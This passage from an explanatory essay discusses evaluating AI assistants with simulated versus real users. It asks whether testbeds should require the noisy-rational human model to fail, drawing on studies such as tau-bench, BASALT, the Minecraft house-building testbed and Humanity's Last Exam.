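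The choice of simulator made a large difference to test scores. On 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people do these tasks. UserLM-8b added demands that weren't part of the original task, such as a particular name for a function, far more often than GPT-4o did. Some of the drop may therefore come from harder tasks rather than more realistic users.

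On τ-bench, UserLM-8b had a User-Sim Index of only 62.0, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with it than with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes this to UserLM-8b's trouble following a complicated role, so a simulator that lowers the agent's success rate is not always more realistic. People chatting with ChatGPT also behave differently from people trying to change a flight, so a model trained on one group may not simulate the other well.

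Trained simulators can be useful as raters too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that, on 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, its trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the users' own ratings than prompted simulators' ratings did. The simulators rated conversations that people had already held, so the test does not show whether the simulators would have asked the same questions.

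### Replacing the simulator with people

The noisy-rational test therefore has a counterpart for language-model agents. Researchers replace the default simulator with real people, keep the agents, tasks and scoring the same, and check whether the agents' scores or ranking change.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test. They trained one copy of a small assistant with a language model prompted to play the user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real conversations. Language models scored both copies and the original assistant in conversations with each simulator. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the three assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

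| Assistant | Score with prompted simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

With the prompted simulator as the user, the two trained assistants were practically tied, 20 points above the original. People found the assistant that had trained with this simulator no better than the original, and they preferred the other trained assistant to it 57.3% of the time. As with the simulated cook, the test was circular, since the assistant looked excellent when the simulator it had trained with also tested it. The fine-tuned simulator did separate the two trained assistants. However, it gave the higher score to the one that had trained with it, and it put the other 12 points above the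 original, an improvement that people didn't notice. Suh and colleagues got nearly the same scores from another simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations, so the lead of the assistant that people preferred wasn't just due to testing it with the simulator it had trained with.

A change in scores or ranking shows that the tasks are sensitive to the user's behaviour, as they should be, and that the simulator simulates that behaviour inaccurately. If nothing changes, the simulator may be good, or the tasks may hardly depend on the user. On a separate benchmark, for instance, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing and not significantly in maths or coding, where success depends mainly on solving the problem. A deliberately unhelpful simulator can distinguish the two explanations. If the scores stay the same with it too, the tasks are insensitive to the user.

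If every agent scores 14 points lower with people than with the simulator, the simulator can still identify the best agent, but it can't predict how often that agent will succeed with people. If two agents swap ranks when tested with people, the simulator can't reliably do either. The two τ-bench studies couldn't detect a swap because each tested only one agent with people.

Trying a second simulator is cheaper but inconclusive, because both simulators can have the same fault. *GAUGE* (2026) changed only the simulator and measured how often simulated users were satisfied even though the task had failed. By one measure, this rate was 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.7% with GPT-5.4, both far above the paper's target of 20%.

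Rankings also take many conversations to check. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time, 165 conversations per agent give a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between them. A 3-point margin would take about 2,050 conversations per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents do the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* suggests using simulators for broad comparisons and having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. A set of that size could reveal a drop of 14 points, but not which of two closely matched agents is better. Running the simulator more than once would show how often closely matched agents swap places by chance.

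## Whether the failure should be required

Researchers could reject every testbed in which the noisy-rational model succeeds. This makes sense for testbeds meant to show that a method can handle human error. If applied to all testbeds, the requirement would rule out many useful ones and let in some bad ones.

### Arguments for a gate

If the noisy-rational model works in a testbed, a method that treats every mistake as a random slip can do well there. A high score therefore can't show that the method would cope with someone who keeps making the same mistake. Ellis and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tested blind agents in StarCraft.

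However, the success of blind agents counts against only some uses of a benchmark. Ellis and colleagues accepted that the old StarCraft battles may require sequences of actions that are hard to discover, such as several units attacking one enemy together. A researcher who studies how agents learn such sequences could keep using those battles. Similarly, a kitchen where the noisy-rational model succeeds may be useful for studying planning, even though it is a poor place to study bad habits.

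Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a deeper reason to care about human error. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that even then, nobody knows a general way to work out what the person wants. Perfect predictions only let the AI copy the person. To do better, it has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, so he calls the error model "the main affair". For example, a perfect copy of the person who walks to work takes the 22-minute route every day. An assistant can recommend the 20-minute route only if it treats the longer one as a mistake.

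Christiano also accepts that a simple error model is roughly right in narrow domains. He thinks inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A driving testbed where the noisy-rational model succeeds may therefore represent driving accurately.

Christiano's argument also counts against using prediction as the gate. A behaviour-cloning model can predict people far better than the noisy-rational model without separating their mistakes from their preferences. Anyone who wants a gate for his reasons should require that the simple model fail to infer the reward.

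Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for more realistic human models in the design and evaluation of algorithms. They want models that vary with the person and the context and change over time. For example, an expert may give a nearly perfect demonstration of a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check an AI's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's energy and motivation can change during a session. Lindner and El-Assady consider the simulated teachers in B-Pref a promising step, but object that these teachers draw on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

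A noisy-rational model with one fixed β leaves all this out, so it would often fail in a testbed with realistic people. But if people in some environment really do make random mistakes, the gate would reject an accurate simulation of them and accept one with an invented bias. A designer who wants realism should compare the simulated people with real ones. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly because these models make learning more tractable.

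Dragan's point in *Optimized Misalignment* that people aren't noisy-rational is a good reason to look for errors in human models, but it makes a simple pass-or-fail test less useful. If people are never exactly noisy-rational, enough data will reject the model in every testbed with real people. Suppose the model predicts that people will take the longer route to work 12% of the time, and they take it 13% of the time. Several thousand recorded trips would usually be enough to detect the difference, even though it hardly matters. Whether a testbed passes would then depend almost entirely on how large a failure the test requires, and there is no natural place to draw that line.

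### Arguments against a gate

On the podcast AXRP, Shah defended the noisy-rational model as "pretty reasonable". In his view, a human model mainly has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the noisy-rational model does both. He had himself led the attempt to learn people's biases in mazes, and found that it helped only a little. Fitting β can also compensate for many biases. The model's success in a testbed may therefore mean that people's mistakes there do little harm, rather than that the testbed is too easy.

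But a good default is only a model to try first. Systematic mistakes can mislead it, so researchers still need environments where it fails, to find out when to use something else.

Inferring goals from behaviour may also be a small part of how an assistant learns what someone wants. Shah expected it to be much less than a fifth. An AI that designs a city could read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. If Shah is right, a testbed that measures how well an AI asks questions may matter more than one full of biased demonstrations. But people's answers can be biased too, and most methods for learning from them use the noisy-rational formula. So the test is still relevant, but it should use the kind of feedback that the assistant will receive.

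Easy environments let researchers study one problem at a time. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues first kept the human model fixed while they compared algorithms for training the assistant, and then compared human models. If they had changed both at once, they couldn't have told which had improved the assistant. A simulated noisy-rational person is useful at the first stage, when the aim is to debug an algorithm. The case for requiring simple human models to fail applies to the second stage, when researchers want to know how well the method works with people.

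More complex environments give people more opportunities to make patterned mistakes, but they also make an assistant's failures harder to interpret. If an assistant leaves a wall half built, it may have misunderstood what the person wants, or it may be bad at building. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents a set of small grid environments for AI safety and keeps them minimal to avoid this confusion. Researchers can add complexity later by changing the settings. The paper also warns against oversimplifying, and argues that an earlier set of safety gridworlds from DeepMind was so simple that it left out essential objectives.

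Patterned mistakes don't require a complex environment. The noisy-rational model fails on the walk to work, which has only two routes. In a more complex testbed, researchers can separate the assistant's ability to do the task from its understanding of the goal by telling it the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO easily built a house in Minecraft when given the plan but struggled to help without it, so its main problem was not an inability to build.

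Many safety tests don't include a person whose goals the AI has to infer. In Pihlakas's environments, an agent has to eat enough but not too much, avoid dangerous squares, leave enough food to grow back, and let another agent have its share. The environment calculates all the scores, so there is nobody for the noisy-rational model to describe. Applying the gate only to testbeds with people in them would still include some where the AI has nothing to infer, because it knows the person's goal from the start. Whether the gate applies should depend on the claim researchers want to make, rather than on whether there is a person in the testbed.

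The result also depends on who takes part. Suppose one person in five always takes the longer route to work, and everyone else always takes the shorter one. A team that records five people has a 33% chance of finding nobody with the habit. The noisy-rational model with a high β then predicts every trip, and the gate rejects the testbed. If exactly one of the five has the habit, the model's completeness over ten days is about 0.43, with a coin flip as the baseline and the habit model as the ceiling. That is below the suggested cutoff of one half, so the gate accepts the same testbed.

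Recording 20 people would reduce the chance of missing the habit to about 1%, but researchers would still have to choose which people to record. The noisy-rational model might work for experienced players of a game and fail for beginners, so the test result applies to a particular group of people using the testbed.

The choice of algorithm also matters. On one StarCraft map, Ellis and colleagues' blind agents learned nothing when trained with one common algorithm but did well when trained with another. A researcher who had tried only the first would have concluded that the map required sight. A badly trained noisy-rational model could lead to the same kind of mistake. Trying more than one algorithm reduces this risk.

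### Failing for the wrong reasons

A designer who needs the noisy-rational model to fail can easily make it fail, for example by swapping the left and right keys so that people repeat the same control errors. A behaviour-cloning model would learn to predict these errors, so the testbed would seem ideal, with the simple model failing and the richer one succeeding. But a method that does well there may only have learned to cope with bad controls.

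This can also happen by accident, as with the fast clock in Overcooked. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the recorded human actions in the game were "do nothing". If designers had to show that the noisy-rational model fails, they would have little reason to slow the clock.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions for AI models, shows what can go wrong when failure is a condition for acceptance. Its makers screened out questions that leading models could already answer, and its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. According to Epoch AI, contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, found incorrect or misleading answers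 to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, later found an error rate of 18%. When the official answer is wrong, even a model that gives the right one appears to fail, so the screening favours such questions.

A gate for testbeds would have a similar effect. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed testbeds have a fault that always makes the noisy-rational model fail, and the model also fails in 30% of the other 90. Then 37 testbeds pass the gate, and the share that are faulty rises from 10% to 27%. Checking the setup first would remove many of the faulty ones, but this takes work, and a designer whose testbed has already passed has little reason to do it.

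Researchers who build language benchmarks have used a similar technique, adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that some model gets wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts the concerns that led to this technique but argues that benchmark designers should address them directly. For a testbed about human error, this could mean deciding which mistakes matter, such as those caused by habit or forgetting, and then checking that people make them.

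Filtering also makes some comparisons unfair. Suppose a team accepts only testbeds where the noisy-rational model fails, and then reports that its new human model beats the noisy-rational model in all ten. The team chose the testbeds because the old model fails in them, so we can learn almost nothing from the result about how often the new model would be better elsewhere.

### What designers have asked for instead

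Laidlaw and colleagues list three aims for their Minecraft testbed. The possible goals should be complex but structured, as human preferences are. The assistant should be able to help in several ways that require different amounts of information about the goal. It can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing the plan. Finally, academic labs should be able to afford to train agents in it.

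None of these aims requires the noisy-rational model to fail. A simulated noisy-rational builder could satisfy all three, even though an assistant with the same human model would understand the builder perfectly. The model does fail on the walk to work, which meets neither of the first two aims. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an approximately noisy-rational model predicted real builders badly, but they had already designed the testbed and used this result to choose a human model.

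The 2021 BASALT competition, described in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), also used Minecraft. It had four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and put two animals in it, and build a house that matches the rest of a village. Participants received written descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward function. Human judges scored the agents by watching videos of two at a time and choosing the one that did better.

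In his newsletter, Shah gives two criteria for the tasks. It should be hard to write a reward function for them, and an AI should be able to pursue many other goals in the same world. The first criterion rules out automatic scoring, because anyone could turn an automatic score into a reward function.

The second criterion responds to a problem with older benchmarks. In many Atari games, a wrong move ends the game, so agents that seek only novelty can score well without receiving a reward. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must move forward, an agent trained with a constant reward earned about a third of an expert's score, largely because staying upright earns points. These environments reveal so much about the goal that an agent can do fairly well without learning anything from people. *BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset from BASALT, also emphasizes that BASALT's tasks require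 human feedback or data, unlike those of most other benchmarks.

BASALT's designers therefore wanted the simple approach of ignoring people to fail, rather than the approach of assuming that people's mistakes are random. They even suggest using the noisy-rational formula to simulate human feedback for quick tests in a related environment where agents chop down trees.

A gate based on prediction would be hard to apply to BASALT. The noisy-rational model needs a reward function to predict what people do, and the designers chose tasks for which nobody could easily write one. The competition also uses a similar model to score agents. Its rating system, TrueSkill, treats an agent's performance as its skill plus random noise, much like Thurstone's account of how people compare options. If the judges shared a bias, such as preferring agents that move quickly, more comparisons wouldn't remove it.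 Shah, Wild and colleagues acknowledge that judges may overlook or overvalue some features, but don't consider this a major problem for a competition in which the aim is to satisfy the judges.

Human judging is also expensive. The organizers expected it to cost about $100 per submission and planned to pay for it only at the end of the competition. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different approaches and did well on different tasks, which the organizers took as support for their choice of tasks. This result is reasonable evidence that the tasks require different abilities, but it doesn't show that any of them tests how an agent handles human error.

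### Alternatives to a gate

Designers could use the noisy-rational test in other ways, each of which supports a different claim about a method that does well.

| Use of the test | What a good result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A gate only for claims about human error | The method copes with the patterned mistakes in this testbed | Whether it copes with other mistakes |
| A reported score | The method works where the simple model captures a known share of people's behaviour | Whether handling human error is what makes it work |
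| Environments where the simple model succeeds and others where it fails | The method's advantage comes from handling patterned mistakes | How large the advantage would be for other people |

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent for the narrower gate. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as morality, humour and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend using people's responses as the standard, but only for benchmarks meant to measure human-like thinking, which excludes a benchmark for proving theorems.

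For the noisy-rational test, this would mean that only researchers who say their method copes with human error have to show that the simple model fails in their testbed. The failure should match the claim, so a method for inferring goals, for example, needs a testbed where the noisy-rational model would infer the wrong goal. Even then, success with people who stick to a familiar route wouldn't show that the method can handle people who put off tedious work.

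Reporting a score avoids the need for a cutoff. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* found a completeness of 24% for the best model it tested of how people perceive randomness, and 95% for a leading theory of how people value lotteries. If the noisy-rational model scored 95% in a testbed, a richer model could predict only slightly better, whereas if it scored 24%, a richer model could predict much better.

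Scores also show differences within an environment that a single verdict would hide, and a researcher choosing which part of it to use would want to know them. Gessler and colleagues judged Overcooked inadequate for testing coordination with strangers, but even after more varied training, scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners differed by 71 points in one of its five kitchens and 44 in another. In their new version of the game, the same training reduced the gap from 138 points to 54 in one kitchen and left it above 200 in another.

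Researchers should explain how they set β when they report the score. Consider again the walker who takes the longer route on three days out of ten. With the best β, about 0.42, the noisy-rational model predicts as well as any model that knows only this frequency, so its completeness is 100%. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* also uses a weighted average over the parameter values a theory allows. With equal weight on β values of 0, 0.42 and 1, the model's completeness is about 20%. The first figure measures how well the model can predict when researchers fit β to data about this person, and the second how well they can expect it to predict when they have to guess β.

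The most informative option is to use both environments where the noisy-rational model fails and environments where it succeeds. Suppose that where the model fails, a new method scores 12 points higher than a method that assumes noisy rationality. If the new method also scores 10 points higher where the model succeeds, most of its advantage probably comes from something other than handling human error, such as better planning. If it scores only 1 point higher there, handling human error is a much better explanation.

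The maze simulations by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues come close to this design. Learning how the simulated people planned helped a lot when they struggled with temptation, but hardly at all when their only flaw was random noise. The simulated people had different biases but faced the same type of maze, so differences between the mazes can't explain the result.

Researchers can't choose the bias of real people, but they can change the environment slightly. They could give one group of commuters a map that shows every route, or slow the game down for half the players. They would then have to check that the noisy-rational model succeeds in one version and fails in the other, since some people will ignore the map. This requires more participants than a single testbed, and is probably worthwhile only when the main claim about a method is that it handles human error.
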